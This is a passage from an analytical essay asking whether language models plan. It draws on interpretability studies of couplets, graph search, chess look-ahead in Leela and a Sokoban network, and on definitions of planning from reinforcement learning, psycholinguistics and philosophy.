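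A language model takes many passes to write a couplet, but unless it writes down intermediate results, it still can't carry out a chain of steps longer than its number of layers, because stored information can only move up through the layers.

### What transformers learn to do on graphs

These results show what a transformer could compute. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) tested what transformers learn to compute through training. They gave small transformers a list of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on the route.

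The training data made a large difference. In randomly drawn graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a six-layer network trained on them did badly at longer distances. When the researchers instead trained a network on graphs designed to have an even spread of distances and no useful shortcuts, it solved nearly all the test graphs. Networks learned in much the same way when the researchers wrote the connections as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

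To find out how the networks did it, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time, noted which changes affected the answer, and reconstructed the chain of operations for 2,000 graphs. In almost every case, they found the parallel method, in which the network expands each point's record by merging it with others. They didn't find it in an untrained network.

This is good evidence that a single pass can search. But these networks were trained only on search, and each position could attend to every other, whereas positions in a language model can attend only to earlier ones.

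The networks also had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and the share of eight-layer training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero. Larger networks didn't reliably need less training, so Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not produce robust search.

Ye and colleagues proved that training on graphs within a network's capacity pushes it toward the general algorithm, while training on graphs beyond its capacity pushes it toward a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. When they removed the oversized graphs from the training data, the networks learned the exact algorithm. The training data may therefore partly explain the failure. Nobody filters ordinary text by difficulty in this way, so a language model may be less likely to learn the algorithm from it.

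*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) also tested large language models. Each graph was a star with several arms of equal length around a centre. The goal was at the end of one arm, and the model had to name the point on that arm next to the centre without writing any reasoning. The arms looked alike from the centre, so the model had to trace the whole path between the centre and the goal.

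| Model | Preparation | Longest arm with better-than-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

These figures are generous, because a model only had to clearly beat chance with one of the five numbers of arms tested. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may get further. Arm length mattered more than graph size, since models failed on a graph with only 13 points but long arms and easily solved larger graphs with short arms.

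The models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. Those trained on five-step arms handled up to eight steps, but those trained only on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is discovering the method when training rewards only the final answer. Saparov and colleagues' networks, trained on easy and hard graphs together, learned to search much further ahead.

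Xu and colleagues use "backtracking strategy" to describe how their small transformer learned to attend along the path from the goal back to the centre. When a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B failed on longer arms, 95% of its wrong answers were points further out on the correct arm, as we would expect if it had traced the path backward and stopped too early. Each point has only one predecessor, so there is never a wrong turn to undo, and this isn't backtracking in cgdl's sense. The experiment is a good test of how long a chain a pass can follow, but it provides little evidence about whether a pass can compare alternatives.

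Writing out the reasoning removes most of the difficulty. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path from the goal, and the models solved graphs requiring 20 steps after only 20 training updates. A model that writes out each step can continue the chain for as long as it keeps writing.

A model can also do real backtracking in the text it generates. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to continue the record of a depth-first search, including its returns from dead ends. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, although larger graphs were harder to learn.

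### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test, because a network has to learn far more than how to follow connections. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses each move in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Even without the search program, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

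In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn takes it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, its internal state at h4 should therefore affect whether it plays the knight move.

The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. For each one, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its internal state for one square into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the state for the target square of White's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Nearly all other squares had a much smaller effect.

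An attention head in layer 12 of the chess network often carries information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of this head's 4,096 attention weights to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect. A probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

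This is strong evidence of look-ahead, since the network uses a representation of a later move to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play at a time. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, and they thought comparing lines in this way might be called search.

A more basic objection is that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. It might recognise a type of position in which giving up the knight works if the rook can reach h4. Changing the state at h4 would disrupt this recognition too, so patching can't easily distinguish it from calculation. The difference should appear in unusual positions, where a general method would still work but a stored pattern might not.

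A sceptic who debated the result online tried this with 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. It solved long checkmates more often than short ones, although people usually find the long ones harder. Leela also estimates its chance of winning, and this estimate averaged about 40% for the checkmates it solved and 30% for those it missed. A player who had calculated a forced mate would be almost certain of winning.

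The author replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often picks the right move because it looks natural. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues had excluded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. The author conceded that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the sceptic accepted that the results would also fit a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead. The low estimates are good evidence that Leela rarely works out a whole checkmate, but only weak evidence that it doesn't look ahead to the player's next move.

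Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found effects from up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though they were weak at that distance. The attention head in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth move. Whether it did so depended much more on how the squares of successive moves were related than on how far ahead the moves were. This suggests that Leela can reuse a mechanism at different points in a sequence, which is hard to explain if it has stored each combination separately. Cruz couldn't determine whether the behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

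### Two lines of play at once

Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves roughly equal probabilities. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz took this as evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves.

This result suggests that Leela takes later moves into account in both lines, but not that it compares the two lines. The move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. Suppose moves A and B each have a score of 2 and a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73%, even though the network's evaluation of A hasn't changed.

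In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the evaluations are largely separate. They studied a newer Leela network and identified the 100 features with the most influence on each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features. In positions where Leela clearly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features in the same set by 67% on average, but those in the other move's set by only 1.8%.

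Leela therefore seems to evaluate its main options in parallel, with little interaction between them until the final scores determine the choice. This meets a modest definition of search, because the network evaluates several options and selects one. Any network that outputs a probability for every legal move does something similar, but Leela's case is more like search because its scores depend partly on later moves.

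In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen. A conventional search program would stop looking once it found this move, but Leela gave it a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers switched off a feature for one of White's pawns, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. The attack on the king had affected Leela's output, but so had considerations that matter only if the game continues.

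### When later layers drop a candidate

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined how Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They passed each layer's state directly to the part of the network that normally produces the final move. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured a check, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The final output was the correct knight sacrifice.

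This could happen because each layer adds information that makes a different move rank highest, without any layer detecting a flaw in the previous top-ranked move. That would be a simpler process than trying moves and rejecting them, as a player does, though it could look similar. The output stage also never receives these intermediate states in normal use, so the moves it produces from them may not be candidates that the network is comparing.

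Sandmann and colleagues also identified 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and a probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy. The researchers suspected that the late layers' bias towards safe play was overriding the solution, because 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them.

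In these puzzles, Leela's later layers suppress an earlier candidate that was the correct move. When the researchers gave Leela the positions after the correct move and after its own choice, it estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move in 97% of cases. This differs from backtracking, in which a program gives up an option because it has failed. So if researchers saw "rabbit" fade in the upper layers of a language model, they would still have to find out why before calling it backtracking.

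### Backtracking in a network with loops

The clearest case of backtracking inside a neural network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that stores its plans in grids matching the board. For example, high activity at a square in the "right" grid means a box on that square will move right.

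The network extends possible routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity appears there. The connections that extended the route then carry that activity back along it and erase the last few steps, which allows an alternative to emerge. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "a form of backtracking".

The researchers also found that when two routes for a box conflict, each inhibits the other until only the stronger remains. When they removed the connections that cause this inhibition, both routes stayed active. The network therefore compares routes directly with each other, which Leela, whose evaluations are largely separate, does not seem to do.

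"Backtracking" is a reasonable name, since the network drops part of a route because that part doesn't work. Unlike in depth-first search, the alternative may already be active elsewhere on the grid.

However, this network is recurrent, meaning its layers feed back into themselves. Its three layers run three times for every move, and its internal state carries over to the next move. In one example with two equally good routes, the network settled on one only during its second move. It also solves 4.7% more levels when researchers show it the opening position ten times before it acts.

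*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network has learned to sometimes move in circles at the start of a level, and that training rewards this because the extra computation time improves its plan.

The Sokoban network can repeat the same operation until it eliminates a bad route, which a language model can't do within a single forward pass. The Sokoban result therefore shows that a neural network can learn to backtrack without writing anything down, but not that a language model can do so in one pass. A transformer might imitate a few repetitions by using separate layers for each, but none of the graph or chess studies found a transformer that does this.

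### Are "rabbit" and "habit" evaluated options?

There is much less evidence that language models keep several options open. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tested this with small models trained to find paths through graphs. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy path, and the three shared no points. When a model solved a puzzle, the researchers took its state before the answer and measured how much information it contained about the correct path the model didn't write. They then divided this by the amount of information it contained about the decoy.

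With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for longer ones, so the models did retain information about the unused solution. We would expect this if they used something like the parallel method, because a model that computes which points lead to the goal would mark both correct paths. But the ratio measures only a statistical association, which doesn't show that the models used the information. The two paths were also equally good, so the task didn't require comparing them.

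The couplet is similarly ambiguous. The model may have evaluated "rabbit" and "habit" as options, or the rhyme may just have activated both words, "rabbit" more strongly because of the carrot. In either case, "habit" would replace "rabbit" once the researchers suppressed it, just as one chess move becomes more likely when another loses support.

A model has evaluated an option only if the option's strength depends on what would follow from choosing it. Claude led up to "rabbit" with a comparison, "like a starving". Researchers could test for evaluation by giving Claude the same first line and telling it not to use any comparisons. If "rabbit" is active only because of the rhyme and the carrot, the instruction should have little effect on its activity at the line break. If the model evaluates how it could reach each ending, "rabbit" should weaken relative to "habit" before the second line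 begins. The test would need many couplets, because an instruction can change a feature's activity for unrelated reasons.

A second experiment could test whether the two candidate words compete. Researchers would suppress "rabbit" at the line break and measure the "habit" features themselves, not just the words Claude writes. If "habit" became more active in the layers above, the two candidates would be inhibiting each other, as the routes in Sokoban do. If its activity didn't change, they would be more like Leela's separate lines of play, and Claude would choose between them later.

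Showing that a model backtracks would require stronger evidence. Researchers would need couplets in which one candidate is active in the lower layers and fades, and another appears only higher up. They could then keep the first candidate active by steering. If the second no longer appeared, rejecting the first had probably triggered it. If the second appeared anyway, the model was already computing both.

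## What would separate planning from higher-order reasoning?

lsy worried that readers would take "planning" to imply higher-order logical reasoning, but didn't say what counts as such reasoning. The phrase could mean drawing a conclusion in several steps, reasoning about one's own reasoning, or deliberately weighing reasons for and against something. There is good evidence that a forward pass can draw a conclusion in several steps, and very little that it can do either of the others, so the objection depends on which meaning readers have in mind.

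### What "higher-order reasoning" could mean

The clearest example of reasoning in several steps is the question about Dallas, where Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the state before it names the capital. Besides swapping Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and the features that promote "Austin", but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it wrote something that wasn't a capital. The model therefore seems to work out the place and the kind of answer separately, then combine them.

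The blog post *LLMs are not the black box you were promised* compares this to what some philosophers would call "higher reasoning". That overstates it, since most people who know both facts would answer without noticing that they had reasoned.

Claude can also use an intermediate result without writing it. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for "4 + 5" make it more likely to write "9", as they would in a simpler sum. Because the sum is then multiplied by 3, these features also activate others that use the 9 as a step toward 27.

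There is much less evidence that models reason about their own reasoning. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates on one path that the sum is near 92, works out on another that it ends in 5, and combines the two to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. They concluded that the model has no insight into the method it uses.

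Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a circuit that by default makes Claude reply that it has too little information. Features for familiar names switch this circuit off. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, these features can still switch the circuit off, and Claude then makes up an answer. The circuit tracks, imperfectly, whether Claude has the facts, but not how it reasons.

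Some researchers do use "planning" for this higher level. Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, separate object-level reasoning, such as doing a calculation, from meta-level reasoning, which they liken to strategic reasoning or planning. Deciding to look up two countries' populations before comparing them, for example, would be meta-level. This use of the word isn't wrong, but it doesn't cover Claude's choice of a rhyme, which isn't a decision about how to reason.

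Someone choosing between two jobs deliberately weighs reasons when they count the pay in favour of one and the commute against it. Most general readers probably take "planning" to mean this, because it is how people plan a holiday or a career. Nobody has shown that Claude treats anything as a reason for or against "rabbit" in this way.

### What planning means in three other fields

In reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a model predicts what each action will lead to. Planning is any computation that uses such a model to produce or improve a policy.

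A standard example is Dyna-Q, a program that learns to find its way through a maze. It keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every move at every position. After each real move, it also practises: it picks a position S and a move A that it has tried before, looks up the reward R and the new position S′ that followed last time, and updates its estimate:

new Q(S, A) = Q(S, A) + 0.1 × [R + 0.95 × (highest Q at S′) − Q(S, A)]

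Suppose all the values start at zero and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The first update for the last move before the goal raises its value to 0.1. An update for the move before that then raises its value to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. Further updates spread the values backward from the goal until the program can follow them from the start. In a maze with 47 positions, a program that didn't practise needed about 25 attempts to find a nearly optimal route. With 5 practice updates after each move, it needed about 5 attempts, and with 50 it needed 3.

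Each update is a table lookup and a little arithmetic. The program doesn't examine its own reasoning or weigh reasons, so planning in this sense requires much less than lay readers would assume. But it does require a model that predicts an action's result. The "rabbit" features represent an ending, but the couplet experiments don't show that Claude predicts the result of choosing it. Claude's couplet might therefore not count as planning in reinforcement learning, for reasons unrelated to higher-order reasoning.

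Psychologists who study speech use "planning" to mean preparing what to say before saying it. In Ferreira and Swets (2002), *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, participants added two two-digit numbers and gave the sum by itself, at the start of a sentence ("... is the answer") or at the end ("The answer is ..."). They took equally long to start all three kinds of answer. Harder problems delayed the start but made no difference to how long the answer took to say. Participants had apparently worked out the sum before they started speaking, even when it came at the end of the sentence. If they had planned only a word or two ahead, they could have started saying "The answer is" while they were still adding, and a hard problem shouldn't have delayed them.

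In a second experiment, participants had to start speaking before a deadline. They started much sooner, and harder problems now also made their spoken answers longer in duration, so people were doing some of the work as they spoke. Even then, there was clear evidence that they planned the sum in advance when it came at the end of the utterance. Ferreira and Swets concluded that how far people plan ahead is "under strategic control".

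This resembles the couplet because people prepared the end of a sentence before they began it. But the opening words, "The answer is", stay the same whatever the sum, so the experiment is evidence of forward planning but not of backward planning.

Addition is also a kind of reasoning, so this is an imperfect example of planning without reasoning. Ferreira and Swets describe a better one, a 1996 study by Antje Meyer in which Dutch speakers produced simple sentences while they heard a distracting word. They started later if the word was related in meaning to either noun in the sentence, but a word related in sound interfered only when it resembled the first noun. They had apparently chosen both nouns in advance but prepared the sound of only the first. People do this in a fraction of a second, without deliberating about which noun to use.

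Speakers don't always plan even that far. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) cite studies in which people who had to describe several objects sometimes prepared only one or two before speaking. Psychologists also use "macroplanning" for larger decisions, such as which points to make when persuading a friend to see a film, and these may well involve weighing reasons. The field therefore uses "planning" for processes both with and without deliberation.

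The philosopher Michael Bratman, in an influential account, treats a plan as a commitment that guides later choices. Someone who decides on Monday to travel by train on Friday stops comparing the train with the car, turns down a lunch that would clash with the journey, and eventually works out how to get a ticket. The plan leaves details open, and the traveller can change it, but normally only for a good reason. Bratman thinks people need plans partly because they can't constantly reconsider everything.

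Bratman's meaning is closest to what lsy had in mind, because the traveller has to reason about how to carry out the plan and notice what conflicts with it. But much of the value of such a plan is that it saves deliberation.

### One without the other

Speakers can plan what they say without deliberating. In the Dallas question, the model reasons in several steps without planning, because "Austin" is the next token and there is no earlier word in the answer for it to affect.

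*What's the plan?* makes a similar point about people, who plan ahead when they speak even though their general ability to plan is limited. A person who always underestimates how long a project will take can still finish a sentence.

The separation isn't complete, though. Finding "accountant" and then "an" also takes two steps. In the couplet, the graph runs from a sound to "rabbit", then to a comparison, and then to "like". If going from Dallas to Texas to Austin counts as reasoning, these seem to as well. Any model that meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition, in which a planned word has to shape the words before it, must take at least two steps. Readers who see the word "planning" are therefore right to expect reasoning in several steps, but they shouldn't expect the model to deliberate or examine its reasoning.

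Researchers could test both abilities with one prompt. "The animal that symbolises Ronald Reagan's party is" leads from Reagan to the Republicans to the elephant, which requires "an". If researchers replaced the features for the Republicans with features for the Democrats, whose symbol is a donkey, the model should switch to "a". Some models might correctly choose "an" before "accountant" and also name the right animal, but still get the article wrong in this prompt. The most likely reason would be that "elephant" became active in a layer too late to affect the article.

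Reasoning through longer problems may depend on planning. *Anticipation in LLMs* points out that each step sometimes follows naturally from the last, but reasoning often needs "some sense of where we're going". In a long proof, for example, many valid steps don't help reach the conclusion. This may be one reason the word "planning" makes people think of reasoning.

### Five possible criteria

The definitions from these fields and from the dispute suggest five things to look for: a representation of a future output, a present choice made to reach that output, adjustment when the goal changes, comparison of options, and commitment over time.

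If nothing in a system represents what it will do later, it is hard to say what its plan could be. But representing a future output isn't enough for planning. A printer may hold a whole page in memory before it prints the first line, and nobody would say that it plans the page. astrange's example of a program partway through a function doesn't meet even this criterion, because the remaining instructions will produce the later output without representing it. The criterion can also be too narrow. Once Dyna-Q has finished practising, its table contains the value of each move but no representation of the whole route.

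The printer fails the next criterion, because it doesn't choose its first line to suit the last. *axes of planning in llms partial lit review* illustrates the difference with two robots that each go one mile north every day. One does so to reach the north pole, and the other just goes north. An observer couldn't tell them apart, but changing the pole's location in the first robot's memory would make it turn, while a similar change wouldn't affect the second. Steering experiments on "rabbit" use the same logic.

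A thermostat is a harder case because it stores a target temperature and turns on the heating to reach it. However, that target is a state of the room, not a future output of the thermostat. A smarter device might heat the house at five so that the heating can stay off at six, when electricity is expensive. People would be much more willing to say that this device plans, because what it does now would depend on what it will do later.

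Checking whether a system adjusts when its goal changes is useful mainly as a test of whether a present choice depends on a later one. Adjustment is too broad to define planning, since a thermostat also adjusts when someone turns the dial. Planners can also fail to adjust when their circumstances change. In another maze, researchers opened a shorter route after 3,000 steps, and Dyna-Q never found it. Dyna-Q was still planning, but its outdated model didn't include the new route, so more planning made it less likely to look for one.

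If planning requires comparing options, we return to cgdl's definition of planning as search. That definition excludes a traveller who knows only one road and works out where to stop for fuel, although most people would call that planning. If two active options are enough for a comparison, the criterion is also too broad. Ferreira and Swets describe a study in which people took longer to start a sentence when its word order was unusual for the verb. The usual order was apparently also active and competed with the one they used. Most people wouldn't say these speakers had compared two plans.

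Commitment over time is the hardest criterion to apply to a language model. The information stored at the line break can't change while Claude writes the second line, because later words don't affect earlier positions. But this is also true of the information stored at "carrot", so persistence isn't enough to count as commitment. The *axes* post says that the model seems to commit to its word once it has started the line. The couplet experiments are compatible with this, but they didn't test what happens when the word becomes hard to reach.

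Researchers could test for commitment by letting Claude start its line and then inserting a few words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. If Claude found a way back to "rabbit" when "habit" would have been easier, that would be some evidence of commitment. If it switched to "habit", it would be choosing again as it went along. But not all planning requires commitment. A chess program is a standard example of a machine that plans, yet it usually searches again after every move and may abandon the moves it expected to play.

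### Applying the criteria

The table compares six cases. The chess engine is a conventional program that searches through possible moves, and Claude wrote the couplet. The last column covers only multi-step reasoning.

| Case | Represents a later output | Makes a present choice for its sake | Adjusts to a new goal | Compares options | Keeps to its choice | Reasons in several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
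| "An accountant" | Yes | Yes | Partly, under steering | Not shown | Hardly applies, as the noun comes next | Yes |
| lsy's prompt asking for the article of "astronomer" | Not needed | No | No later goal | Not shown | Doesn't apply | Not needed |
| Couplet | Yes | Yes | In 70% of tests with an injected word | Not shown | Not tested | Yes |
| Dallas question | Not needed | No | No later goal | Not shown | Doesn't apply | Yes |
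| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone changes how it scores positions | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Human poet | Usually | Usually | Yes | Often | Often, but can revise | Often |

Only the columns for representing a later output and for making a present choice for its sake separate the chess engine, the poet, the couplet and "an accountant" from the other two cases. Requiring a comparison of options would exclude both language-model examples in the first group on present evidence, and requiring commitment would exclude the chess engine. Counting reasoning in several steps as planning would include the Dallas question, which few people would call planning.

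lsy could object that the table gives different entries to what may be almost the same computation, only because in one case the noun is still to come. This is a good reason not to rest much on the article example. The couplet is less vulnerable, because "rabbit" affects words that Claude writes several passes before it writes "rabbit" itself.

### Planning as a matter of degree

The table gives "an accountant" and the couplet nearly the same entries, although the couplet is clearly the more impressive example. Yes-or-no criteria miss the difference in distance. The *axes* post avoids this problem by treating planning as a matter of degree. It proposes these scales:

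- how far ahead the model represents its output
- how specific the representation is
- how many options the model considers
- how far the constraints on later output depend on one another
- whether the model works back from a future constraint or only saves information that might be useful
- whether the plan is written down or internal
- whether the model decides once or re-evaluates at every step

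On these scales, the "an accountant" example is specific but covers only a word or two, while the couplet example is specific over a whole line. The post also describes ParaScopes, the writer's earlier experiments, which found evidence of planning about 5 to 10 tokens ahead in ordinary text. A model's state contained much more information about the next paragraph at the paragraph break than during the previous paragraph. Ma and Rui's probes found something similar at the line break in verse, but the post's writer has done few tests so far of whether the model uses the information.

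None of the five criteria covers dependence between constraints, but that dependence explains why Blocks World seems to need more planning than a couplet. The post, in turn, has no separate scale for adjusting to a new goal.

The scales don't set a minimum for what counts as planning. A weather forecast can cover the next ten days in great detail and include many possible outcomes, so it would score highly on the first three scales. But it isn't a plan, because the forecaster doesn't choose the weather. The scales are therefore best for comparing systems that already make present choices to suit later ones.

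The post and *What's the plan?* use "implicit" and "explicit" differently. In *What's the plan?*, planning is implicit if the representations are inside the model and explicit if the model writes them down. The post has a separate scale for that distinction. It uses "implicit" for saving information that might be useful later and "explicit" for changing present behaviour because of a future constraint. Claude's couplet is therefore implicit planning in the paper but explicit planning in the post.

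## How much the word matters once the mechanism is agreed

Olah thinks people argue over whether language models "understand" anything partly because they "don't really have productive language for talking about these problems", as he told *Time* in March 2025 (Perrigo, *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*). He said they really want to ask about mechanism. On this view, once people agree on what the "rabbit" features do, it hardly matters what they call it.

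### Barring the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about the meaning of some expression. He offers a test for such disputes, beginning with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and the question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but never gets from its front to its back. Anyone who separates these two meanings of "go round" has nothing left to argue about.

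To apply the test, we look for a sentence that doesn't use the disputed word but that the two sides still disagree about. It must be a sentence that would lead both sides to accept the original one if they came to accept it, and to reject the original if they came to reject it. If we can't find such a sentence, the dispute is probably verbal.

For questions like "What is planning?", Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own numbered term. Planning₁ could mean representing a later word and choosing earlier words to lead to it, and planning₂ could mean searching among alternatives, ideally with backtracking. Olah and cgdl could then agree that the couplet is evidence of planning₁ and that nobody has demonstrated planning₂ in it. The table does the same for the wider argument between Olah, lsy and cgdl.

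| Claim without the word "planning" | Who holds it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Something corresponding to "astronomer" is active before Claude writes "An" | Olah, and the other two don't dispute it | No disagreement |
| Choosing "An" this way takes higher-order logical reasoning | None of them | No disagreement |
| Claude would do almost the same computation if the prompt contained "astronomer" | lsy; Olah didn't answer | A factual question that nobody has tested |
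| Claude searches among possible endings for its line | Olah thinks one might describe it this way; cgdl thought search impossible | A factual question, still open |
| A model can't backtrack while it produces a response | cgdl | False over many passes, open for a single pass |
| Most readers will expect higher-order reasoning | lsy; Olah gave no estimate | A factual question about readers |

Several factual questions remain, but they don't all meet Chalmers's condition. If Olah and cgdl agreed that Claude searches among endings, cgdl would probably accept the word "planning". If they agreed that it doesn't, Olah would probably keep the word anyway, because he also relies on the way Claude writes toward its candidates. They would then agree about everything that happens in the model but disagree about whether to call it planning. Their dispute over the word is therefore mostly verbal, although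 whether Claude searches is still a factual question.

*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. The burden is lighter here because cgdl began by explaining what "planning" meant "in my mind", and Olah replied with a list of what he meant by it.

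The test is less useful for lsy's complaint, which is about the word itself and so disappears when we bar the word. Chalmers thinks words matter when they have fixed connotations. In his example, people may agree on what was done to a prisoner, yet their attitude to it can depend on whether they call it "torture". lsy's point is also about a word's connotations, though much less depends on "planning".

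### Flying and running

Some commenters in the Hacker News thread used analogies to try to settle whether a language model has "thoughts", and the analogies apply equally well to planning. rongrobert pointed out that we say a car drives, not that it runs, to avoid confusing two ways of moving over the ground. danielbln replied that we say both planes and birds fly, even though they use quite different mechanisms. Someone else brought up submarines, which most English speakers wouldn't describe as swimming.

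miraculixx answered that "to fly" just means to move through the air with wings, which planes and birds both do, while "to plan" means "to reason with intent", which language models don't do. This shows why the analogies can't settle anything. "Fly" covers planes because its meaning says little about mechanism, and whether "plan" is equally undemanding is exactly what people disagree about.

The analogies do help show when a shared word misleads. People who hear that a plane flies don't expect it to flap its wings, because they have seen planes. Hardly anyone has seen what happens in a forward pass, so readers have to fill in the details from their own experience of planning.

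### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about programmers. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he still has to show. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's warning that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something.

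The essay *Truly Part of You* describes one of McDermott's examples. A program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second node G1073, the program no longer seems to contain much information about happiness.

We can try this on Claude by calling the "rabbit" feature F1. F1 still responds to text about rabbits, is active at the line break, and makes "like" more probable, and suppressing it still changes how the line ends. These claims remain true because they rest on measurements. "Forward search" loses much more of its meaning if we call it G0034, because we can then say only that two features for possible endings were active together.

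McDermott also criticised people who named parts of a program after what they hoped those parts would do. The Anthropic team had expected Claude to improvise and called the result "planning" only after the experiment, so "planning" is a less wishful name than "UNDERSTAND" was.

### For and against mental vocabulary

Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that such words can mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. She is replying to the usual defence, that the words are shorthand and researchers know what they mean by them. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that the name "chain of thought", commonly used for a model's written reasoning, has already led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable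 research.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan accepts words like "believes" as shorthand for a precisely defined mechanism, as long as nobody is likely to read more into them. He thinks this condition no longer holds because today's models are so convincing. He adds that ordinary usage may eventually change to accommodate such models.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) are more critical in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. They use "glosslighting" for the practice of giving a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, benefiting from its everyday associations, and falling back on the technical meaning when someone objects. They define it by its foreseeable effects, so it needn't be deliberate. One of their examples is the paper that made "chain of thought" popular. Its text leaves open whether a network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that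 the method "elicits reasoning", with no quotation marks around the word "reasoning" itself.

Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, does something similar. Its passage on rhyme puts "thinking" in quotation marks, as if to warn readers not to take it literally, but the sentence before it leaves "plans" unmarked in "Claude plans ahead". A reader could reasonably conclude that the thinking is a metaphor and the planning is not, although the marks aren't a reliable guide. The summary's list of findings omits them when it says that Claude "thinks of possible rhyming words" and that models "may think on much longer horizons".

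A critic could call this glosslighting, especially since Olah turned to the mechanism when readers objected. That charge would be harsh for "plans ahead", because what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude is close to what people ordinarily mean when they say a poet planned a rhyme before writing the line. "Hallucinates", another of LaCroix and colleagues' examples, is further from its ordinary meaning, since a model has no perception to go wrong. The charge fits "think on much longer horizons" better than "plans ahead", because the experiment behind it covered a single line of verse.

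Much of the wording in this field is ambiguous in the same way as "planning". *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) reports that 32 of 81 papers on language models used anthropomorphic terms, and sorts such wording into three levels. On that scale, "features for 'rabbit' raise the probability of 'like'" would be neutral. "The model plans its rhyme" would probably be ambiguous, because it is correct on one reading and suggests a human ability on another. "The model ponders how to end its poem" would be plainly wrong.

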